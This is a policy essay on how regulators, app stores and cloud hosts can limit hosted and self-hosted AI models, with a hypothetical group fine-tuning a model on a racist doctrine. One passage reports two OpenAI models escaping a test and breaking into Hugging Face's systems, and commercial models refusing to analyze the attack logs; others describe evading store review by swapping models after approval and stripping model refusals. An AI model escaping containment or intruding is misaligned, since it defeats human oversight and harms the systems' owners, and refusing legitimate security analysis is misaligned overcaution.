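eSafety (2025) announced in November that Hugging Face had changed its terms following concerns about its compliance. According to eSafety, Australians had downloaded models from hubs like Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children and survivors of abuse. The new terms require all account holders to minimize the risk that people will use their models for this purpose or to make pro-terror material. An Australian rule may therefore have changed the contract for uploaders around the world.

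The announcement gave no figures for models removed or accounts closed. The July 2026 audit that Stan reported still found popular tools on Hugging Face that would undress a person in a photo. That alone doesn't prove a breach, because the standard covers sexual images of children and the audit did not test for compliance with it. But these tools can also be used on photos of children, and an uploader who has added no safeguards would have trouble showing "appropriate steps", as would one who deliberately removes a model's refusals and advertises it as uncensored.

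The same announcement reported a clearer result against a UK company that ran three of the world's most widely used "nudify" services. The services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians and had featured in cases involving school students. The company had marketed them as able to undress "any girl" and offered "schoolgirl" images. eSafety issued a formal warning in September 2025, and the company withdrew from Australia. It could withdraw quickly because customers had to use its servers. Hugging Face could likewise block downloads from Australia, but that would not affect models already on people's computers. The company's withdrawal also did not stop people in other countries from using its services.

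### GitHub's objection

GitHub disputed that it was a model distribution platform. The regulator, eSafety, told GitHub in emails from May and June 2025 that GitHub's terms probably lacked the required duty on uploaders. It also raised Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model whose training data had included child sexual abuse material and which, according to research, people had used to make more such material. eSafety wrote that the original might be gone from GitHub but that the same or substantially the same model was still there. It published the emails a year later.

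GitHub replied that it was poorly suited to distributing models. It blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MiB, and its separate feature for large files has limits of 2 to 5 GiB and restricts bandwidth. It said it sometimes hosts code and documentation related to models, often with links to models stored elsewhere.

On June 5 eSafety rejected this argument. It said that distributing models only had to be "a" purpose of the service, not its main one, and pointed to GitHub Models, a feature that gives developers access to a selection of models. It also said that users could upload a model by splitting it into several files, and that if GitHub allowed this, it did not matter that the service was "ill-suited" to it. eSafety also claimed that "models" included supporting code and documentation, even code for running a model stored on another website.

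GitHub answered that users could not upload anything to GitHub Models and that it did not host the models listed there. It argued that its main site fitted the definition of a social media service, which would put it under a different code. It also worried that it could not detect misuse of models it did not run. The published emails do not show a final outcome.

eSafety has the better argument on the main point, because the definition asks what a service allows and the explanatory statement expressly mentions code-sharing sites. Its claim about supporting files is more of a stretch, but it would have practical consequences. On eSafety's reading, for example, the small GPT-4chan files that a user put on GitHub could bring its duties into play if people used the model to make pro-terror text.

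No penalty against GitHub, Hugging Face or any other model hub appears to be public as of early December 2026. eSafety is willing to sue a large foreign company. Dundas Lawyers' *Internet law* reports that eSafety has sued the messaging service Telegram in the Federal Court, alleging that it failed to detect and remove pro-terror material. But eSafety's guidance says it generally pursues systemic failures, so a single bad model is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

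### What the standard leaves out

The standard applies to a service "wherever it is provided from", but only so far as the service reaches users in Australia. A hub could therefore keep a model available everywhere else.

Under the standard, material that someone generates with a hosted model but keeps off the hub is generally not part of the hub's service, so the hub doesn't have to search for it or remove it. But according to the explanatory statement, the hub's reporting tool must accept complaints about material generated by its models. If a parent found an abusive image on a phone and knew which model had made it, the parent could report it to Hugging Face even if the image had never been on the website. Hugging Face would then have to investigate, and might have to restrict the model under section 15(4).

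None of this affects the example community's use of a model on members' own computers, because nobody is providing an online service. The group server could be covered. The explanatory statement says that an individual can be the provider of a designated internet service, and one user in Australia is enough to bring a service within the law. If the server's model could generate material that Australia would refuse to classify, and had no effective controls, the administrator could have the same strict duties as a company that runs an image generator or chatbot, including a duty to prevent pro-terror outputs. The same could be true of the public app. The group would then have heavier legal duties than Hugging Face, but to enforce them, eSafety would first have to discover the server, and it would have little power over an administrator in another country.

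### Is the doctrine pro-terror material?

For new material to count as pro-terror, it must be material that Australia would refuse to classify, and it must do at least one of three things:

- counsel, promote, encourage or urge a terrorist act, directly or indirectly;
- give instruction on carrying one out, directly or indirectly;
- directly praise one, where there is a substantial risk that the praise might lead someone to commit another.

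Material that experts or officials have verified as pro-terror also counts. Australian criminal law defines a terrorist act, roughly, as serious violence or the threat of it, meant to advance a political, religious or ideological cause through intimidation.

The community's doctrine doesn't urge violence, explain how to commit it or praise it, so it meets none of the three tests. Teaching contempt is probably too remote from an attack to count as "indirectly" encouraging one, because the definition requires encouragement of a terrorist act, not just of a general attitude that might lead to one. The explanatory statement says that people often spread pro-terror material to create racial and religious divisions, which is a reason to restrict that material but doesn't make every racist text pro-terror.

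The model's individual answers could still break the rules. If a user asked about a gunman who had attacked people the group despises, a model trained on the group's writings might praise him. To upload the model to Hugging Face, the group would therefore have to take steps against such answers, even though the doctrine itself is lawful. It could add examples of the model condemning violence to the training data and keep the rest of its teaching.

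The rules also exempt material that a service can reasonably be seen as offering for public debate, entertainment or satire. This depends on context as well as wording, so a historian's archive could contain a terrorist's manifesto that a recruitment app could not. The community hardly needs the exemption for its doctrine, and the exemption would be a weak defense for an app that praised massacres to potential recruits.

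Other Australian rules might apply to the doctrine, but less severely. eSafety's guidance lists racism among the themes that can make high-impact material unsuitable for people under 18. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which covers age-restricted material, sets separate duties for model distribution platforms. These rules mainly aim to protect children and would not stop adults from using the model.

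A court would probably read section 13 as requiring a hub to enforce only the ban on class 1A and 1B material, because the explanatory statement describes the duty that way and the standard's stated purpose is limited to that material. Read literally, however, the section requires a hub to enforce the "community standards" in its own terms. Hugging Face's standards restrict content that promotes discrimination, so the literal reading could legally require Hugging Face to act against the group's model once it knew about it. Even then, a hub could avoid this duty by deleting its rule on discrimination.

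### The law that will replace the standard

The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* says a government review concluded that the codes and standards had provided important protections but were "no longer sufficient". In November 2026 Parliament passed a broader law. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that it makes online services, including AI chatbots, responsible for protecting users from seriously harmful material and conduct. The September draft, the Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, would have repealed the existing standards 12 months after royal assent. If the final Act kept that timetable, the rules for model distribution platforms will lapse around the end of 2027.

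Some of the new powers already apply. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that eSafety can issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites that people predominantly use to make fake nudes. The September draft directed these notices to app stores and search engines. That power would be a poor fit for a general-purpose hub like Hugging Face, since most of its models have nothing to do with nudity.

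The new law is also unlikely to cover the community's doctrine. UTS (2026), a comment on the draft from the University of Technology Sydney, argued that the draft's idea of safety was too narrow in practice to cover risks to democracy or fundamental rights. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) also mentioned religious material when considering what the law should exclude. A community that presents its doctrine as a religion would have a particular interest in any such exclusion.

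## DeepSeek's app and Gab's servers

A public chatbot app needs a store to list it and usually a hosting company to keep it online. In 2025, regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek's app, with mixed results, while its models remained free to download. Apple refused to list the social network Gab's app, and Google removed it from its store. Gab later lost its hosting and payment services, but it was back online in about a week and eventually ran on its own servers.

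### Three regulators and one app

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also runs a chatbot on its own servers, available through an app or a website. The regulators objected to how the chatbot service handled personal data.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek for information on January 28, 2025. The company replied the next day that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, that European data protection law did not apply to it, and that it had already removed the app from the Italian stores. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected the legal argument and ordered DeepSeek to restrict its processing of the data of people in Italy, immediately and permanently. Among other violations, the Garante cited storage in China without the required safeguards, a privacy policy available only in English, and the lack of a representative in the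 European Union. The Garante made no request to Apple or Google. When it issued the order, the website still worked and existing users could log in. No decision lifting the order appears to be public.

In South Korea, DeepSeek accepted the Personal Information Protection Commission's recommendation to suspend its app, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. The app was removed from both Korean app stores on the evening of February 15, 2025. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) cites an estimate of about 1.2 million Korean smartphone users in late January and reports that people who already had the app could keep using it. The commission could only advise these users to delete it or stop entering personal information.

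The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek published a privacy policy in Korean and let users refuse to have their data transferred or used for training. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that downloads resumed on April 28, although the commission had not yet verified that DeepSeek had deleted the prompts already sent to Volcano.

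The German case left the decision to Apple and Google. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) found that DeepSeek was breaking Article 46(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires safeguards when a company sends personal data to a country whose protections the EU has not recognized as adequate. On May 6 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to comply, stop the transfers or withdraw its app from the German stores. DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the EU, did none of these.

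On June 27 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection used Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content. The platform must review the notice promptly, but it decides what to do. According to the commissioner's *Jahresbericht 2025*, both companies refused to block the app. The commissioner planned to use their internal complaint procedures and said out-of-court dispute settlement could follow. No outcome appears to be public.

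The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should become "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complex data protection disputes. The concern is reasonable, because Apple and Google would have had to assess how well Chinese law and DeepSeek's contracts protected German users. Their refusal also shows that a regulator's opinion may not be enough to get an app removed. DeepSeek's cooperation explains the removals in Italy and South Korea better than pressure on Apple or Google does.

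### The models outside the app

None of these measures stopped anyone from using the weights. A person who runs DeepSeek's R1 model at home sends no prompts to DeepSeek, so there is no transfer to China for a regulator to prohibit. Hugging Face kept hosting R1, and the model's permissive license allowed other companies to serve it. Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud on January 29, 2025, and Amazon announced it for its cloud customers on January 30, the day of the Italian order. Customers could use the model under Microsoft's or Amazon's data protection terms.

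The United States has since tried to remove DeepSeek's technology, not just its app, from government computers. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any third-party products developed using them, according to *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (Associated Press, 2026). The order does not cover private computers or personal use. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking the third-party products as a major challenge. An agency can search its phones for the DeepSeek app, but a supplier may have built a modified DeepSeek model into software with a different name. A government would have far more trouble finding the model on computers it doesn't own.

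Data protection law could in theory apply to a model's weights, because a model can memorize personal data from its training text. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notes that erasing one person's data may require deleting or retraining the whole model and, after an open release, every copy. The commissioner was arguing that companies must respect people's objections before training starts, since it may be too late afterward.

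### From data protection to values

The legal grounds for acting against DeepSeek's app do not apply to a value limit. The regulators examined where DeepSeek sent people's data and what it told them about it, and DeepSeek satisfied the Korean commission enough to return without retraining its model. A notice under Article 16 must also identify something illegal. The example community's doctrine is lawful, so a regulator could not report the doctrine itself.

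The practical results carry over better, since they would be the same if the complaint concerned racism. Removing an app from a country's stores stops new downloads there, but it does not delete the app from people's phones or close the website. The developer can be out of reach in another country, leaving the store as the only party a regulator can pressure.

A regulator could also use data protection law against the group's public app without considering what the app teaches. Strangers would reveal their religious and political beliefs to the app, and the GDPR gives such data extra protection. If the group stored the conversations carelessly, a European authority could order it to stop. But the group could comply by keeping fewer records and writing a proper privacy policy, and still teach the doctrine. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so it would not normally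 cover a member's private conversations on a laptop.

### Gab's loss of services

Gab, which Andrew Torba founded in 2016, attracted many far-right users who objected to the rules of larger social networks. Apple refused to list Gab's app. Google listed the app, then removed it in August 2017 for breaking Google's rules on hate speech. People could still open Gab in a browser, so the site continued without either store.

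In October 2018 a gunman killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh, shortly after posting about his intentions on the social network Gab. Within days, PayPal and Stripe stopped processing Gab's payments, Joyent stopped hosting its site, and GoDaddy, where Gab had registered its web address, told it to find another registrar.

Gab went offline for about a week. It returned after another registrar, Epik, accepted its domain name, and it took money by check and in cryptocurrency. It later moved to its own servers. By early 2024, more than five years after the outage, Gab had expanded to offer its users chatbots.

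Even with its own servers, Gab still needed a registrar, a company to carry its internet traffic and some defense against attacks that flood a site with requests. But it needed only one willing company for each job. Gab also took on work that a large host would have shared, and in 2021 a hacker stole a large collection of its users' posts, private messages and passwords.

Gab survived, but its exclusion may still have limited its growth. It never came close to the size of the main social networks, and a phone app might have brought in many people who would not look for its website. Nobody can know how large it would have become with one. Its survival does show that a committed group with some money and technical skill can keep operating after losing all these services. The example community would find this easier than Gab did because it serves a few hundred members rather than the public.

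### What Apple and Google prohibit

Both stores' rules would allow them to reject the group's public app. Apple's App Review Guidelines prohibit discriminatory or "mean-spirited" content about religion, race, national origin and "other targeted groups", especially if it is likely to humiliate or harm them. The guidelines generally exempt professional satirists. Apple also quotes a judge's remark about pornography, "I'll know it when I see it", in telling developers that it will reject anything it considers over the line.

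Google Play's hate speech policy addresses the group's case more directly. It prohibits apps that promote violence or incite hatred against people because of characteristics such as race, religion, disability or caste. One of its examples is content asserting that a protected group is "inhuman, inferior or worthy of being hated". A doctrine that some people are inferior by ancestry fits that example almost exactly. If the group ranked people by intelligence or temperament instead, it could argue that Google's list does not cover those traits, but Apple's broader wording would still give Apple a reason to refuse the app.

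Google also has a policy on AI-generated content, which makes developers responsible for ensuring that their apps do not generate content the store prohibits and requires a way for users to report offensive output without leaving the app. Apple has no equivalent rule specifically for generative AI, according to *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026). Apple can still apply its general rules to a chatbot, but they give less detail about what a developer must do to prevent bad answers.

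Before approving an app, a store can examine its code, description and screenshots, and try it out. Afterward it can read reviews and complaints. It normally cannot read conversations between users and the developer's server, or see which model the server is running. The group could submit its app with a polite general-purpose model and, after approval, switch to one that follows the doctrine without sending the store an update. That would break the rules, but the store would probably find out only when someone complained.

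### An audit of face-swap apps

Daffalla and colleagues tested how well image apps in the two stores prevent abuse. They searched for "face swap", collected 420 apps and found 155 that worked and let a user put a face from one photo onto a body in another. The rest had other features, failed to run or had left the stores. The researchers tried four pairs of AI-generated pictures in each app, using men and women with light and dark skin. Each pair had one picture of a clothed person, used for the face, and one of a nude body. The researchers paid for access where necessary and did not try to trick the filters.

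Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) completed every swap, 16 blocked some and 30 blocked all. The share that completed every swap was 80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's rule on AI-generated content may explain this statistically significant difference. That is plausible, but the stores also carry different apps from different developers, so the comparison cannot isolate the rule's effect. The Android result is more informative about enforcement, because 41 of 70 apps allowed what Google's rule requires developers to prevent.

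The researchers also looked for warning signs that a store could check automatically. None of the apps advertised itself as a tool for making nudes. An app's popularity, its description and the bans in its terms of service did not predict whether it had a filter. The researchers therefore recommend that stores regularly test a sample of AI image apps by hand.

Testing a text model for a hateful doctrine would be harder than testing a face-swap app for nudity. A tester can see at once whether a picture shows a nude body, and can use the same four pairs on every app. A chatbot might answer twenty ordinary questions harmlessly and reveal the doctrine only when someone asks whom to marry or hire. The tester would also have to distinguish endorsing an idea from explaining it. The face-swap apps looked innocent in the stores, though, while a group seeking converts has to tell people what its app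 is for. A reviewer can reject the app if its description states that purpose, and if the group hides the purpose, it will reach fewer of the people it wants.

### What a cloud company can see

The general acceptable-use policy of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, prohibits illegal activity, violating other people's rights, and encouraging violence, terrorism or other serious harm. It has no separate ban on hateful speech, so a lawful doctrine that rejects violence may not breach it. AWS applies an additional policy to its AI services, which prohibits using them to harass or harm specific groups, or to encourage such harm. A model that advises people not to employ a supposedly inferior class would be more likely to breach this policy.

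AWS can drop a customer without proving that it violated either policy, because the standard customer agreement lets AWS end a contract for any reason with at least 30 days' notice. It can act faster if a customer breaches the agreement, as it did with Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. AWS suspended Parler in January 2021 over posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler was offline for about a month before it returned with another host.

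How much a cloud company can see depends on what the customer rents. With an ordinary server, the company knows who pays, how powerful the machine is and how much traffic it handles. The company controls the hardware but does not routinely read customers' files. Encrypted connections hide the conversations from anyone between the phone and the server. The group's administrator could load the model there and look like any other customer running a private chatbot.

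Prompts sent to a model-serving product such as Amazon's Bedrock pass through software that Amazon runs. AWS uses automated abuse checks on Bedrock, so it could detect some forbidden uses without waiting for a complaint, though it says it does not store prompts and answers by default. The group can avoid this inspection by renting a plain server. If the model is small enough, the group can avoid AWS altogether by running it on a computer in the administrator's house.

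If the host discovers the group server and cancels the contract, members lose access from their phones until the administrator moves the files elsewhere. He can keep a backup ready. Generating text for a few hundred people takes far less capacity than running a social network, so he would have many smaller hosts to choose from. A cancellation would hurt the public app more, since new users might not wait for it to return. Neither the host nor the store could delete the weights from a member's laptop or stop that copy from running.

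### Apps that load any model

Members could also run the model on their phones without a group server or an app of their own. Apps such as PocketPal AI, available from both Apple's and Google's stores, let a person load a model file and run it on the phone. Like the developer of a media player, the app's developer does not know what users open with it. Apple and Google would not find the doctrine when reviewing the app, because it is in the model file that the programmer sends and a member opens later.

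Google's policy could make the developer of such an app responsible for its output, because the app's main purpose is conversation with an AI model. But the developer cannot test every file users might load. A filter for all output would have to run on the phone, handle many languages and distinguish a sermon from a history lesson. Blocking known files by their hashes would stop only exact copies. An approved list of models would be more effective, but it would also exclude harmless models that researchers and hobbyists make for themselves.

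Google has faced a similar problem with apps for reading social networks. In 2019 Gab adopted the software of Mastodon, an open network of independently run servers, so general-purpose Mastodon apps could connect to Gab. The developers of one app, Tusky, blocked Gab. In 2020 Google threatened to remove several other apps because of hateful content that users could reach through them, even though the developers ran none of the servers. Blocking Gab was technically simple because an app has to contact a server at a known address. An app can run a model file stored on a phone without contacting a server, so there is no address to block.

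An app store could reasonably reject a model-loading app that advertised the doctrine or linked to the group's file. Banning every model-loading app would take a useful private tool away from many people to inconvenience a few hundred. Those few hundred could still run the model on a laptop, where they can install software without an app store.

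## China's content rules and DeepSeek's weights abroad

China requires public AI services to uphold the state's official values, and DeepSeek's downloadable R1 model refuses many questions about Chinese politics or answers them with the party line. People abroad can retrain the model to answer such questions, as the American company Perplexity did with R1 1776, which it published in February 2025. In 2026 American officials debated whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, but none of their main proposals would have erased copies already downloaded.

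### What the 2023 rules require

Seven Chinese central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The measures apply to any organization or individual that uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Offering a model through an API counts as providing a service.

Article 4 requires people who provide or use these services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, twelve official values that include patriotism, harmony, and democracy as the Communist Party understands it. It also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination. So a public chatbot in China could not lawfully teach the example community's doctrine if the doctrine ranked people by ethnicity.

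Services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. For the assessment, technical guidance from February 2024 recommends that providers keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and that the model refuse at least 95% of them. This refusal rate gives engineers a training target that the phrase "Core Socialist Values" does not provide.

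A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the incident. It must also act against customers who use the service illegally, keep records and report the misuse. The authorities can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

China has since added to these rules. Labeling rules that took effect in September 2025 require providers to mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata, and people who post such content online to declare it. A national standard on the security of generative AI services followed in November 2025. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article on AI that supports research and calls for closer monitoring of risks.

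### Self-hosting inside China

The 2023 rules exclude companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. According to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the final version dropped the word "develops" from an earlier, broader draft and covers only those who serve the public directly.

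The exclusion doesn't mention private individuals, but someone who runs a model alone at home offers no service to the public, so these rules don't require them to file anything or make the model uphold official values. A public app would clearly be a service to the public, but a group server is harder to classify because the rules don't define "the public". Officials might or might not regard a few hundred members with passwords as a private circle, and would be less likely to if the group was recruiting.

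Other laws still apply to someone who self-hosts. China's Criminal Law punishes inciting subversion of state power and, in serious cases, inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination, whether a person or a model wrote the words. Those offenses generally require spreading the material. But in serious cases, just possessing material that promotes terrorism or extremism is also a crime, so a private archive of such output from a model could be evidence against its owner.

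Surveillance makes it risky to share what a model generates in China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Chinese officials tolerate open weights partly because they are confident of their control over the domestic internet. People must verify their identity several times to get online and use the large platforms, so the authorities could probably trace an attempt to reach a mass audience. Webster adds that the most capable models can require millions of dollars of hardware. The hardware requirement is a less important obstacle than surveillance, since a model small enough to run on a laptop can write a pamphlet.

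### Political refusals in R1's weights

Observers disagreed at first about where R1's political refusals came from. Refusals caused by a filter in DeepSeek's app would not affect a downloaded copy. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025) stated that the censorship appeared to be absent when the model ran locally.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that R1's censorship persisted in private copies. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive topics using an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They then gathered questions on these topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and discarded any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe. They needed this step because an existing set of China-related prompts contained many harmful requests, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high had also refused about 83%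 of that set. They kept only the questions that R1 censored, which left about 10,030.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step on every question in the final set. For 97.3% of them, it gave a stock answer favorable to China, for example that Taiwan has always been part of the country, and it refused to answer the rest. The number of questions shows that R1 censors a wide range of subjects, but not how often it censors political questions, because the researchers removed every question it answered normally.

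DeepSeek's V3, an earlier model, censored only about 13% of the same questions. The researchers had chosen the questions based on how R1 responded to them, so a different model was likely to score lower. Still, the gap suggests that Chinese law does not require a company to build all its political limits into the weights. DeepSeek could have relied more on filters in its own app, and foreign users would then have received a less restricted model.

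A slanted answer can be harder to notice than a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 frequently censored topics. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer did. Naseh and colleagues' method would have missed these cases because it counted only responses with no reasoning. A keyword count is a crude measure, though, because a model may write more in its reasoning than in its answer.

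### What tests of R1 1776 found

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, named its modified version of DeepSeek's R1 "R1 1776" after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. R1's MIT license let Perplexity change the model's political behavior and publish the result without asking DeepSeek.

DeepSeek had also made a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models, and Perplexity retrained a model of this size too. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) report in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that Perplexity had tested the smaller model on a fixed set of questions and found it free of political censorship. Rager and colleagues used a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss and can find ones that a fixed list would miss.

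DeepSeek's political limits spread to its 70-billion-parameter model, which refused to criticize the Chinese Communist Party even though it was built on American weights. The program did not find such censorship in Perplexity's version at full precision, but refusals in line with the party's positions reappeared in a quantized copy, which stores the weights as rounded numbers to save memory.

That result matters for self-hosting because people often run quantized copies on home computers. It shows that a company can retrain a model, test it and still miss refusals that appear in the version people use. A self-hoster who found those refusals could retrain the model again. The result comes from one model, so it doesn't establish that quantization generally restores old limits.

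Other groups have also altered R1. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions that refuse fewer political requests but keep R1's reasoning ability. It concludes that R1's censorship is not permanent, but is more than a surface layer over a neutral model. The results for R1 1776 support both points, since Perplexity removed most of the censorship but some of it could return.

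### The American dispute of 2026

American officials objected to Chinese models mainly over cybersecurity and the alleged theft of American technology. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the administration considered several restrictions in 2025. One was to add Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist. Another was to make American companies that hosted Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all the restrictions. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, June 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing.

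The debate intensified on July 16, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks. Administration officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation (training one model on another's output), but they did not condemn open weights in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios defending legitimate distillation while rejecting the "large-scale, covert" kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that used such large-scale, covert distillation.

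David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Nvidia organized an industry letter arguing that open weights strengthen competition and give customers control over their own data. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days late, and that Anthropic did not sign but said it opposed a ban. Masnick argued that restrictions would backfire because the rest of the world would keep building with Chinese models.

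Supporters of regulation disagreed about how to treat Chinese models. In Just Security, *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argued for restrictions alongside testing, while *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed that models from any country be required to pass tests for cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control before entering the American market. The second proposal is fairer to Chinese developers but would not address political slant, since a model could pass all three tests and still repeat the party's position on Taiwan.

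The White House's AI framework of early August set up a voluntary arrangement for reviewing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly did not restrict open models once developers had released them, but that policy on Chinese models remained "far from resolved". As of October 15, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government had neither put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation nor banned their models from the commercial market. No general ban appears to have followed by early December.

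The government had more success with its own computers, as when it ordered federal agencies in October to remove DeepSeek. Congress has considered going further, but its proposals also focus on the government and its suppliers.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies, and companies selling them software built on restricted models | Introduced October 1, 2026 |
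| Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill | Department of Defense | Not law as of mid-October |
| House committees' recommendations | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive critical infrastructure | Published November 20, 2026 |

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the House committees also recommended an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

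### Copies that people had already downloaded

An Entity List designation mainly restricts what people may supply to the listed company. It might persuade Hugging Face or a cloud company to stop dealing with DeepSeek, but running a saved copy of R1 would not clearly become illegal. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Most of those chokepoints no longer apply once someone has downloaded the model.

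Many copies of these models also exist. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2026, according to *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) points out that people also share the files by torrent, and that after enough fine-tuning it is hard to say when a Chinese model has become a new American one.

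The Senate's defense bill tries to solve that problem by covering "derivative models", including those fine-tuned or quantized from a restricted model. R1 1776 would probably qualify, even though an American company made it to remove Chinese censorship. The bill uses a model's ancestry because officials can define ancestry more easily than values. The clause would not apply to private self-hosters.

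### The same tools for opposite values

In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that renamed copies carry a Chinese model's original training and behavior into other products. It also warned that people could strip the safeguards from a recent Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A company that adopts a model without examining it may pass on Beijing's political limits by accident, but a group that knows about the limits and objects to them can retrain the model.

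The same is true of limits set by American developers. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stan reports that commercial American models then refused to analyze the logs because they contained attack code, so Hugging Face used its own copy of a Chinese model, GLM 5.2. Hugging Face had a legitimate reason to switch models, but someone with worse intentions could have done so just as easily.

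The example community could start from R1, and its programmer could fine-tune the model on the doctrine despite China's ban on promoting ethnic discrimination and any refusals in the weights. Dissidents in China could use similar methods to make R1 discuss the Tiananmen protests honestly. Unlike the community's members, who would be breaking no law at home, the dissidents would risk prison if they shared what the model wrote.

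Beijing could still limit foreign access to future models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could keep the next DeepSeek model inside China, but copies of R1 would remain on computers abroad.

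## The European Union's ban on nudification systems

Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers open-source releases as well as commercial apps, but a general-purpose image model stays legal if its provider builds in adequate safeguards. The ban mostly doesn't apply to individuals who use a model privately. The EU has no similar ban on systems that generate hateful text. Its laws against racist speech punish people who publish such text, but generally not people who only generate it privately.

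### What the ban forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans practices that lawmakers consider unacceptable, such as social scoring. Nudification was not originally among them, and the European Commission did not propose adding it when it set out to simplify the Act in November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the ban to the Council, which represents national governments and included the ban in its negotiating mandate in March 2026. The European Parliament proposed an equivalent ban at the same time. In an April note, the Council of the EU (2026) recorded that both institutions wanted narrow wording so that harmless systems would stay legal.

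The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions. One covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for people with a legal right to generate it, such as police officers investigating a crime.

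Each prohibition applies to three acts:

- **Placing on the market.** This means supplying a system in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free.
- **Putting into service.** This means supplying a system directly to its first user, or for one's own use.
- **Use.** This is illegal only if the user's purpose is to make the forbidden material. Someone who gets a nude picture by accident has not broken the ban.

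The regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, exclude cartoons, invented people and pictures that reveal no intimate parts from the ban. A person may brighten an existing nude photo but may not make it more revealing.

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court.

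### Safeguards for a general-purpose image model

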